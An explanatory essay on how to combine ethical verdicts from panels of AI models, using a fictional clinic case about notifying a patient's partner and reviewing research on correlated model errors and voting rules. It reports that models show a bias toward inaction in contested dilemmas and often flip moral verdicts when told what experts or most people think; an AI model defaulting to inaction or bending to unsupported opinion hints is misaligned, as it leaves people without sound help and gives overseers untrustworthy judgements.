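# When several AI systems disagree about an ethical choice: voting, vetoes, deference and escalation

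## The decision to be made and a case to work with

AI systems that act on people's behalf sometimes face ethical choices, such as whether to pass on private information or carry out a doubtful instruction. One way to handle such a choice is to have a panel of several AI models judge the same case. Each model returns a verdict, which may be a yes or no, a ranking of the options or a score. The verdicts often differ, but the system still has to act, so it needs an aggregation rule, which is a fixed procedure for turning the verdicts into one decision. Handing the case to somebody else also counts as a decision.

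Researchers already build panels of this kind. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) describes a method for merging the moral judgements of four or five language models into a collective one. Splits are also common. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (2026), Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues put medical dilemmas to five models, which disagreed on 27 of the 59 that all five answered.

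Much of the relevant theory predates these panels. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual opinions into collective choices, developed around human voters. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) applied it to self-driving cars, proposing that a car could decide by vote because ethicists have not agreed on principles that engineers could program into it. The method used 18 million comparisons between crash outcomes, collected from 1.3 million people through a website called Moral Machine, to model each voter's preferences. It then merged those models into one and applied a voting rule to each new dilemma. Those votes represented people's preferences, but it is much less clear whose opinions are represented when the voters are AI systems on a panel.

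### Four responses to a split

The simplest way to settle a split panel is to vote. The system counts the verdicts, or averages them if they are scores, and acts on the result. A cautious designer may require a supermajority, such as four votes out of five. A veto lets one model, or a set number of models, block an action whatever the others answer. Deference means adopting the verdict of another judge, either because that judge is more reliable or because it has a better claim to decide. Escalation means suspending the decision and passing it to a human or some other higher authority.

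Most working systems would probably combine these procedures. A system could vote, let any model veto the winner, and escalate whenever one does. Baum and Slavkovik argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025) that choosing the procedure is itself a moral decision, and that seeking outside input or holding off on action is also morally significant. Their point is more persuasive when the same five verdicts lead to different actions depending on the rule.

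### The clinic case

The case that follows is fictional, numbers included. A clinic runs an AI agent, a program that can take actions such as sending messages as well as answer questions. The agent learns that a patient will not tell a partner about a serious infection. It has three options:

- D: tell the partner now.
- P: give the patient 48 hours to tell the partner.
- W: say nothing.

Before it acts, the agent has five models score each option for moral acceptability, from 0 to 100. Models 1, 2 and 3 each give D 70, P 60 and W 20. Model 4 gives D 5, P 80 and W 50. Model 5 gives D 0, P 80 and W 50.

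| Rule | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of first places | D 3, P 2, W 0 | D |
| Borda points (2 for first place, 1 for second, 0 for last) | P 7, D 6, W 2 | P |
| Mean score | P 68, D 43, W 32 | P |
| Veto for any score under 10 | D has a 5 and a 0 | D blocked; P and W remain |
| Four of five first places | No option has more than 3 | No decision |

The models' scores are the same in every row, but the rules differ in how much of that information they use. Majority voting uses only first choices, so a model that scores D slightly above P counts as much as one that scores D as close to intolerable. The mean also uses the distances between scores. Models 1, 2 and 3 each score P ten points below D, 30 in all, while models 4 and 5 together score it 155 points above D. This is enough to justify choosing P if a point means the same thing for each model, which nobody has shown. The veto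 removes D but does not choose between P and W, though that choice is easy here because all five models score P higher.

Noothigattu and colleagues remark that well-studied voting rules often give completely different outcomes on the same votes. But they also proved that if the votes behave like a very large number of noisy readings of one shared scale of merit, all the common rules accept the option at the top of that scale, so the choice of rule hardly matters. In the clinic panel, by contrast, three models put D first and the other two put it last. Five votes are too few to be sure, but this split suggests two camps more than random error around a common ranking.

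Doctors face the same choice, and official bodies differ on it. In the UK, the *Confidentiality* guidance from the doctors' regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), lets a doctor tell a close contact who is at risk of serious harm from infection if the patient has not done so and "cannot be persuaded to do so". For HIV, the American Medical Association (AMA, 2022) also tells doctors to try persuasion first and then, where local rules permit, allows them to notify the partner without naming the patient. The World Health Organization (WHO) is more restrictive. Its *Consolidated guidelines on differentiated HIV testing services* (2024) require that services that help to notify the partners of people with sexually transmitted infections always be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with D.

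Option P resembles an existing practice that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, calls "contract referral", in which the patient agrees to notify a partner within a set time. *Case and Commentary* (2005), a teaching case in the AMA's ethics journal, describes a situation close to the clinic's. Its preferred answer is to ask the patient to stay and plan treatment and counselling, which also gives the doctor more time to persuade the patient. It lists making a note in the chart and doing nothing else as an answer to avoid.

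So much of the professional guidance recommends trying something like P first and using D only if that fails. This supports P but doesn't show that it is right in this case, because the patient has already refused and we don't know whether two more days would change that. P may also not settle the matter, since the agent faces a new decision if the partner still doesn't know after 48 hours.

### Doing nothing is also a choice

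The bottom row of the table is "no decision", which a clinic cannot carry out. Unless somebody has programmed the agent to do otherwise, the patient goes home and the partner hears nothing, which is outcome W. A rule that demands broad agreement has therefore led to W, even though every model on the panel scores W below P.

The remedy is to choose in advance a default action for the system to take while it waits for a decision or if the panel reaches none. The clinic might make P the default and start the 48 hours at once, while a human looks at the case. Or it might keep W as the default for only a few hours, if a human can answer that quickly. Either choice could be defensible.

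Keeping silent can harm the partner, who may have HIV without knowing it. According to the CDC's *Partner Services* page, 15% of the partners whom US health departments tested through their notification programmes had HIV and had not known it. The figure comes from a 2007 review and covers partners in general, not the partners of patients who refuse to tell them, so it gives only a rough idea of the risk. Disclosure can also do harm, and the GMC tells doctors to consider the distress it may cause the patient, the chance that the patient will stop engaging with treatment, and the damage to trust if people come to think doctors readily disclose such things.

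This can lead to two kinds of error. A false permission occurs when the system allows an action it should have blocked, such as telling the partner when telling is wrong. A false block occurs when the system blocks an acceptable action, such as when a veto stops the agent from telling the partner even though telling would have been fine, and the partner stays exposed. A stricter rule generally means fewer false permissions and more false blocks. Blocking is the safer choice for some actions, but in the clinic that depends on how bad the infection is and how long the partner goes without knowing.

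Which outcome follows from "doing nothing" depends on how the clinic has set things up. Suppose its software sends partner notices automatically every evening unless someone cancels them. The three outcomes are the same as before, but now doing nothing leads to D, and staying silent requires someone to cancel the notice. Other things being equal, a sensible judge would give the same advice under both arrangements, but language models often give different advice.

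*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions that reverse the "default trajectory", meaning what happens if the decision-maker does not step in. In one version of a dilemma, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if told to; in the other, the friend will do it unless stopped. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so its answers have only inaction in common. Eight models, most of them small or fairly old, gave this pair of answers in 6% to 55% of cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate but made the opposite error more often than any other model, favouring intervention both times in 23% of cases. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) had already found a stronger preference for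 inaction in models than in people.

Lee and colleagues chose their 218 dilemmas by having a language model answer as five different moral philosophers and keeping the cases in which at least two of these personas consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models chose inaction in both versions of these dilemmas about 30% of the time on average, compared with about 12% for the dilemmas that had not been selected. Five further frontier models also showed more bias towards inaction on the contested dilemmas than on randomly drawn ones. The bias thus seems to be strongest in contested cases, which are the ones people would want a panel for. When models 4 and 5 give W a respectable 50, part of that score may simply reflect that W is the option in which the agent does not act.

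### Two reasons for combining verdicts

The row of the table that the clinic should follow depends on why it consulted five models. It may have hoped that five verdicts would get closer to the right answer than one. Or it may have thought that people hold conflicting moral views on confidentiality, that no agreed answer exists, and that a decision affecting all of them should treat those views fairly.

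Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, separates these aims with two everyday disputes. In the first, Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. One of them is right, and each opinion is evidence about which. A decision-maker who already knows that the cinema is closed can ignore Alice's belief. In the second, Carla and Dan are planning a holiday, and she wants to ski while he wants to snorkel. Neither is mistaken, so they need a plan that both can accept. Moral disagreement is awkward because it could call for either treatment. Robinson notes that even if there is a correct answer about whether to tell the partner, there may be good reasons to compromise, such as the need for a result that people can accept. A designer could also pick one moral theory and apply it regardless of who disagrees, but that helps little when the dispute is about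 which theory is correct.

The two aims favour different rules. Someone who wants the right answer can treat verdicts as imperfect measurements. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer, 2012) assumes that a correct outcome exists and specifies how votes stray from it. The best rule then returns the outcome most likely to have produced the votes. Only some common voting rules fit that description when voters err independently. This approach permits unequal weights, and *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (2021) allows for giving voters more weight where there is evidence of their expertise. Fair treatment instead favours equal weights for the views at stake, a veto, or an option that nobody finds terrible. A citizen who has often been wrong keeps a full vote, and a minority with a grave objection may deserve protection even if it is probably mistaken.

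In the clinic, the two aims lead to different questions about the same scores. If the aim is truth, the question is whether models 1, 2 and 3 reached their identical scorecards independently. If they learned from much the same data, their three votes for D may carry little more information than one. If the aim is fairness, the question is whose views the models represent, because the clinic owes fairness to the patient, the partner and the other people who live under its policy, not to the models. If models 1 to 3 reflect one moral outlook and models 4 and 5 another, a head count favors the first outlook only because the clinic happened to include more models that share it. Neither aim gives much support to the three-to-two majority for D, at least until the clinic knows more about where those three votes came from.

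A single rule may sometimes come close to serving both aims. Robinson points out that a truth-seeking method that gives everyone's view an equal say might be about as acceptable to the people affected as a compromise would be. *Epistemic Selection of Costly Alternatives* (2023) gives a less encouraging formal result. It examines participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which public projects a city should fund, and finds it difficult to design rules that recover the best set of projects, especially when the rules must also meet common standards of good voting procedure. Budgeting differs from resolving a moral dilemma, so the result does not carry over directly, but it is a reason to decide which aim comes first before choosing a rule.

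The clinic's question is partly factual and partly ethical. How likely the partner is to catch the infection is a factual question, so a model with a good track record in medicine should get more weight on it. A model's track record offers little guidance on how far a patient's privacy should give way to a partner's health, because there is no agreed set of correct answers to check it against.

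## Choosing the panel and measuring how independent its members are

The clinic's three votes for D should count as three only if the models that cast them could have made mistakes independently. The usual argument for polling several judges, which goes back to the jury theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, depends on the same condition.

The theorem concerns a group that picks one of two answers by majority vote. It assumes that one answer is correct, that each judge picks it more than half the time, and that the judges err independently, meaning that one judge's error on a case makes another's neither more nor less likely. Under those assumptions, adding judges makes the majority more reliable, and with enough judges the majority is almost always right.

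If five independent judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. This is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (30.9%), exactly four are right (36.0%) and all five are right (16.8%). The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², because there are ten ways to choose the three. With nine such judges, the majority would be right 90.1% of the time.

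When each judge is right less than 50% of the time, the theorem implies the opposite, that adding judges makes the majority less accurate. If each of the five judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time. A panel could include such judges by accident, because a model that does well on average can still do worse than chance on a particular kind of case, and other models may have trouble with the same kind.

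Suppose that 60% of cases are straightforward, and each of five models gets 97% of those right. The other 40% contain something misleading, and each model gets only 30% of those right. The bias towards inaction that Lee and colleagues found, which was strongest on contested dilemmas, could have this effect. Each model is still right about 70% of the time, but the majority is now right only 66.5% of the time, so the clinic would do better to ask one model. A very large panel's accuracy would fall to 60%, since it would get almost every straightforward case right and almost every misleading one wrong. Unanimous verdicts would also be less reliable, with about 12% of them wrong, compared with 1.4% for five independent judges of the same average accuracy.

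The models in this example never copy or talk to each other. Their errors coincide because the same cases mislead all of them.

### How many votes a panel is worth

To measure the overlap, a designer can give the models a set of cases with known answers and write down a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one. The error correlation between two models is the ordinary correlation between their two records. It is 0 if their mistakes coincide no more often than chance would produce, and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases. Averaging it over all pairs gives the mean error correlation, and from that the effective number of votes for a panel of k models:

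effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean error correlation)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where ten interviews on one street give a pollster less information than ten across a city. Averaging judgements cancels some of their random error, but not the error they share. The formula gives the number of independent judgements whose average would vary as much as the panel's. Five models with a mean error correlation of 0.39 have 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.39) ≈ 1.95 effective votes.

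| Mean error correlation | 3 models | 5 models | 9 models | Most that any panel can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 5.00 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.46 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.69 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.36 | 1.43 |

The last column is 1 divided by the correlation. The effective number of votes summarizes overlap but does not by itself give the accuracy of a majority vote. In the example with the misleading cases, the error correlation is about 0.5 and the five models have about 1.6 effective votes, yet their majority vote is less accurate than a single model.

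### Nine models, about two votes

The 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama from 2024 and 2025. For two of the datasets, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each item in these two datasets had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. For a third dataset, also with 100 labels per item, the models chose the more plausible of two hypotheses, and in a separate test they chose the better of two AI answers. Kohli used 1,000 items for each task and also simulated how the panel would have done if the same models had erred independently.

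| Task | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single model | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| More plausible hypothesis | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two AI answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member once, by a margin that could easily be chance. This comparison is slightly unfair to panels, because Kohli needed the correct answers to identify the best model, and someone without them might pick a worse one. On the first set, the nine models averaged about 67.5%, so the panel scored four or five points higher than a model chosen at random would on average. That is a real benefit, but far smaller than a designer would expect from the simulation.

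All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items in the first set, and they were right on 90.9% of those. When any model disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Agreement was therefore some evidence of correctness, but the models were wrong on about 9% of unanimous items, whereas nine independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. Weighting each model by its accuracy raised the panel's score on the first set from 72.0% to 72.2%. A standard statistical method that estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone lowered it to 70.7%. Neither method recovered more than 11% of the shortfall from independence on any task. A third method, which chose weights to offset the correlations, recovered 21% on one task but made the panel worse on another. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking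 the models to reason step by step slightly reduced the number of effective votes, to 1.94.

People seem to overlap less than models do. Kohli estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators on the same items, roughly double the figure for the models. But the human estimate is rougher because it came from drawing ten labels at random from each item's 100, as if annotators were interchangeable, instead of following the same people from item to item.

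When good models are wrong, they are more likely than weak ones to make the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for those factors.

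The cause is less clear. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models' outputs may be converging despite surface differences. Another likely reason is that accurate models no longer make careless mistakes, which tend to differ between models, and fail mainly on questions with a very tempting wrong answer. Either way, a clinic that simply buys the five strongest models can expect them to fail together fairly often.

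### An older experiment with 27 programs

Engineers faced the same problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system follows the majority. A mistake in one version should be harmless if the others don't share it. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

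Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification, which Knight and Leveson had improved after problems in an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program that they had strong reason to trust.

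The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. Some of the mistakes were ordinary. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot to check for one of those angles.

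Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to propose N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment used student programmers, a small problem and a casual development process. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own published experiments. They added that they could find no test of independence in the study the critics had contrasted with theirs, and that a NASA-led group had since found dependent failures in a different set of 20 programs. They had concluded only that independence did not hold for the problem in their experiment.

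The critics were right that the experiment could not settle how well the method works in general, but they had no evidence that a better process would restore independence. The reply's figures are more useful than the dispute for judging the method. On average, a single program failed on 700 inputs in a million, and a group of three deciding by majority vote failed on 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one. Voting therefore made failures about 17 times rarer, but they were still about 40 times as common as independence would predict.

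Later work mostly fits this pattern. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports that an average group of three failed about a quarter as often as a single program in the NASA study. In a later flight-control experiment, whose programs were better and had fewer faults in common, the average group failed about one-thirteenth as often as a single program. Bishop concludes that diversity is a useful safeguard against leftover mistakes but does not replace careful quality control, and that it inspires the most confidence when the individual programs are already likely to be sound.

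In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Two or more of their 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Majority voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard. In the clinic, the case description that all five models read plays the same role as the specification. If it doesn't mention how the infection spreads, five quite different models may make the same guess.

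### Which differences help

Choosing models from different companies makes their errors only slightly more independent. In Kohli's study, pairs of models from the same family had an error correlation of about 0.44, while pairs from different families averaged 0.39. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and the closest pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes.

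Lower correlation may also help less than it appears to, because how often models fail together also depends on how often each one is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula. If two models each accept a false claim with probability p, and their errors have correlation r, they both accept it with probability p² + r × p(1 − p). If p is 20% and r is 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. But if the less correlated pair is also less accurate, with p at 25%, the figure rises to 11.1%.

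Real models showed a similar pattern. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. They also cite Chen (2026), which found that the frequency of co-failure, where every model fails on the same item, limits how much voting can help, because a vote can't recover a right answer that no model gave.

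A less obvious difference, in how models build their answers, may be more useful. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Answers with similar patterns of wording and structure compress better together than separately. After correcting the measurements for length and the mix of characters, Tieman and Markou used them to measure how differently two models build their answers.

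Pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, although the average correlation was modest, at about −0.2. Differences in what the answers meant did not predict fewer shared errors once this measure was taken into account. Under majority voting, panels of five chosen to vary more on the measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels. That improvement is small but easy to get, because the measure needs only samples of the models' writing and no answer key. When four of the five members had to agree, the more varied panels mostly just reached fewer decisions.

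### When nobody has an answer key

Nearly all of these results depend on tasks with correct answers, but in ethics people dispute which verdicts are errors. Even Kohli's data show some of this difficulty. All nine models were "wrong" on 51 items in the first set, and 36 of those came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the same answer as the models, so some of the supposed errors were minority readings of an ambiguous sentence. A clinic that scored its models against majority opinion on confidentiality would have the same problem on a larger scale, and would partly be measuring how closely the models conform to that opinion.

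*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the clinic's situation because it covers subjective judgements. It compares five models' scores with those of three human raters on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On two subjective criteria, the average correlation between two models' scores was about 0.35, almost the same as between two people's. The correlation between a model and a person was only 0.21 on one criterion and 0.24 on the other. On a criterion that raters could check more objectively, the correlation between a model and a person rose to 0.42, close to the 0.47 between people. Combining models moved the result towards the models' shared view instead of the human one.

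For moral questions, this suggests comparing models with models, models with people, and people with people on the same cases. If the models agree with each other as closely as people do, but don't agree with people, they probably share some tendency that people lack. The models may still be right, since people can be wrong about ethics too, but their agreement is poor evidence that the wider public would accept the verdict.

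A second measure is how often two models contradict themselves on the same case. The clinic could ask each model, in separate conversations, whether telling the partner now is permissible and whether it is impermissible. A model that says yes to both has made a mistake, whatever the truth about confidentiality, and if two models do this on the same case, they share a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues apply this method to factual claims to estimate a minimum rate of shared error without labels showing which claims are true. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the contradictions alone were enough to establish a rate of at least 11%.

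The check misses cases where two models are consistently wrong. It also catches fewer errors as models get better at avoiding contradictions, so a clean result from a careful model is only mildly reassuring.

Lee and colleagues' paired dilemmas are a moral version of the same test, since a model that favours inaction in both versions has let an irrelevant feature decide its answer. A clinic could also record the cases in which each model changes its verdict when the default changes or the options are reordered. It could count each change as an error and use the correlations between the models' errors in the formula for effective votes. The result would cover only this kind of instability, so a panel could do well on it and still share a deeper moral blind spot. But it would be more relevant to the clinic than a score on sentence pairs, because it would come from dilemmas like the clinic's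 own.

### Copies of the same model

The extreme case of dependence is a panel that contains the same judge more than once. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, built juries by asking one model the same question several times with some randomness in its answers. On one dataset, the error correlation between repeated answers was 0.94 to 0.97 for models in the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula, five repeated answers are worth about one vote for the Qwen3 models and about 1.3 or 1.4 for the MiniMax models. Repeating a question can still reveal that a model is unsure.

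Copies of the same model can also have different names, so a designer who relies on company names can end up putting both on the panel. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

If models 1, 2 and 3 turn out to be near-copies and the clinic gives them one vote between them, D's lead of three first places to two becomes a lead of two to one for P. But models 4 and 5 also gave almost identical scores, and if they share a vote as well, D and P tie at one each. The mean scores and the Borda count favour P in all of these arrangements, so of the three results, only the majority for D depends on how the clinic counts the copies.

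Identical scores on one case don't prove that two models are copies, since independent judges often agree on easy cases. The clinic would need to see identical scores across many cases, preferably difficult ones. How it should count the models' votes also depends on its aim. If it wants the correct answer, near-copies should have roughly one vote between them. If it wants to treat conflicting views fairly, suppliers shouldn't be able to increase a view's share of the votes by releasing another version of a model.

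### Picking members and checking them again

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that if models err independently, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. When errors overlap, a candidate's value also depends on how much information it adds to what the chosen members already provide. Their method builds a panel by repeatedly adding the model whose answers provide the most new information about the correct label. It beat selection by accuracy alone on two sets of exam-style questions and one set of film reviews.

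They also work out how much error remains however many models join. In their model, each case has a hidden difficulty that affects all the judges. If each judge is right 70% of the time and the hidden scores behind their errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited panel with the best possible counting rule is wrong about 23% of the time. (This correlation is between the hidden scores, so it is not directly comparable with Kohli's 0.39.)

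Selecting members by the new information they add requires labelled examples, which the clinic has for medical and legal questions but not for the moral one. The clinic could begin by screening candidates on questions with settled answers and dropping the weak ones. This has to come first because a model that answers at random makes errors that are almost uncorrelated with those of other models, so it would look like an ideal panel member if the clinic measured only error correlation. The clinic could then test the remaining candidates for contradictions and order effects on realistic dilemmas, compare their writing as Tieman and Markou did, and have any near-copies share a single seat.

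Three to five members are probably enough. In Kohli's data, five models provided 90% of the effective votes that nine did. Removing a single model raised the panel's accuracy on the first set in six of the nine cases, by as much as 1.3 points. Adding a different kind of judge, such as a person, may well help more than adding a sixth model, though Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels would restore much independence.

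If the clinic's aim is fairness, it should choose members that cover the views of the people its policy affects, and correlation between their errors matters less. Two models that agree because they represent a widely held view are serving that purpose. It is harder to show that they represent it, and a low correlation between their verdicts doesn't prove that they do.

These measurements go out of date because suppliers keep replacing their models. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same judges on fixed sets of answers. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up raised accuracy on one dataset from 46% to 62%, but most other upgrades made no reliable difference. No judge was best on every dataset. The newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers it was comparing swapped places.

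The clinic should therefore record the exact model version that gave each verdict and repeat its tests whenever a supplier changes a model. The tests need not be large, since Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled after about 200 to 300 items. Retesting is worthwhile even when the new version is clearly better, because more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so a panel can lose effective votes while every member improves.

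## Finding out what the models disagree about

The clinic's five models split three to two between telling the partner now (D) and giving the patient 48 hours (P). Random variation could explain the split, since a model doesn't always return the same verdict twice. The models may also have assumed different facts or read the instructions differently. Or they may agree on the facts and the instructions but weigh the patient's privacy and the partner's health differently. Only the last of these is a moral disagreement, but the scores would look the same in every case.

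Testing for the causes in that order makes sense because the early tests take little effort and each one removes something that would confuse the later ones. A designer who compares two models' moral priorities before checking their facts may mistake a disagreement about infection risk for one about privacy. The clinic's test results below are fictional, like the rest of the case, and the causes of a real disagreement would seldom be so easy to separate.

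### Ask again, then change the wording

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Developers can reduce this randomness but can't always eliminate it. Mitsuyama and colleagues used the lowest randomness setting in their study of medical dilemmas, and one of their models, DeepSeek-R1, still gave differing answers across three runs on 9 of 60 cases.

A little randomness can make a panel split often. Suppose a panel consists of five copies of one model that answers yes nine times in ten. All five would answer yes only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the panel would split in about 41% of votes even though its members are identical.

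To test whether models disagree by more than chance, researchers can put the same case to each model several times, in separate conversations, and compare how often a model differs from itself with how often it differs from the others. In Mitsuyama and colleagues' study, two runs of the same model gave different answers at most 10% of the time. Two different models differed in 21% of comparisons, even though the study used each model's most common answer over three runs, which removes some of the randomness. Chance therefore explains only part of the disagreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports a similar pattern among models that judge the safety of AI answers. The models were reasonably consistent with themselves but differed substantially from each other.

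Suppose the clinic asks each model ten times. Models 1 and 2 put D first nine times, model 3 does so six times, and models 4 and 5 never do. D gets a majority only when models 1, 2 and 3 all put it first in the same round, which happens 49% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6), so the three-to-two majority in the original table was about as likely as not. The clinic should replace each single verdict with the model's average over the ten runs, and note that model 3 puts D first only slightly more often than not.

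Asking a model the same question repeatedly won't reveal whether its verdict depends on how the story is told. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models judged each dispute in its original form and in altered versions. Small edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repeating the question could change. Retelling the same events from a different point of view changed 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered disputes and found the core conflict intact in all of them.

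The instructions mattered even more. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the dispute the same but changed where the instructions appeared, or whether a model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, the verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time. Their sample gave equal weight to every type of verdict, including the more ambiguous ones, so the figure may be too low for ordinary cases. But if a clinic sends its five models slightly different prompts, those differences alone could cause a split.

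A hint about what other people think can also change a model's verdict. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, gave nine models questions with two possible answers, then asked again with a line saying, without giving reasons, that experts or most people favoured one of them. On factual questions, hints towards the right answer corrected 40% of wrong answers, while hints towards the wrong answer overturned 32% of right ones. On moral questions, where "right" meant matching the label in ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements, both figures were 37%. Telling the models to judge independently made them resist good and bad hints about equally.

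The equal figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Before any hint, the models matched the moral labels only 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing, so they had little basis for telling a good hint from a bad one. The models were also fairly old, and their results varied a lot. Misleading hints overturned 13% of the moral answers that GPT-4o had matched to the labels, and 68% of GPT-4o-mini's. Even so, a bare claim about other people's opinions often changed a moral verdict, which is reason enough to keep such claims out of the case description. The clinic's agent shouldn't tell the panel what the doctor would prefer. It should also write the case from more than one point of view, shuffle the options, and treat any verdict that changes as unsettled.

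Variation within a model can be informative, though. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, the disputes on which a model gave inconsistent verdicts were also the ones where altering the text changed its verdict most often. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which covers non-moral tasks, treats variation within a model as a sign that the question is ambiguous. When model 3's answers vary, the clinic should check whether its description of the case leaves something out.

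### Find the facts each model has filled in

The dilemmas in Mitsuyama and colleagues' study had a median length of 18 words, too short to include most of what a doctor would want to know. A model given such a short description has to guess the missing details, so two models can apply the same moral view to a case and reach opposite verdicts because they assumed different facts about the patient.

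The clinic can ask each model to list the facts its verdict depends on and mark any missing from the description. The lists will suggest where the models differ, but a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. To test whether a disputed fact affects the verdict, the clinic should add it to the description, first one way and then the other, and see whether the verdict changes.

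Suppose model 4's list includes the assumption that the notice to the partner would name the patient, while models 1, 2 and 3 have assumed that it wouldn't. The clinic leaves patients' names out of its notices, as the AMA advises. Once this is added to the description, model 4 raises its score for D from 5 to 40. It goes no higher because a partner may well guess who the patient is.

A panel shouldn't vote on a fact that somebody can look up. If nobody can look it up in time, the clinic can run the case under each assumption and see whether one option does well under both. For example, P might do well under both if most models still score it highly when they assume the patient is unlikely to change their mind.

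On factual questions, disagreement between models is a useful sign that one of them is wrong. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and measured how low a probability a second model assigned to the words of that answer. On a broad set of exam questions, wrong answers scored as more improbable than right ones 73% of the time. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer only 59% of the time, because models are often confident when they are wrong. All the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and the questions had correct answers. The result supports checking any premise on which the panel disagrees, but it doesn't extend to deciding which moral verdict is mistaken.

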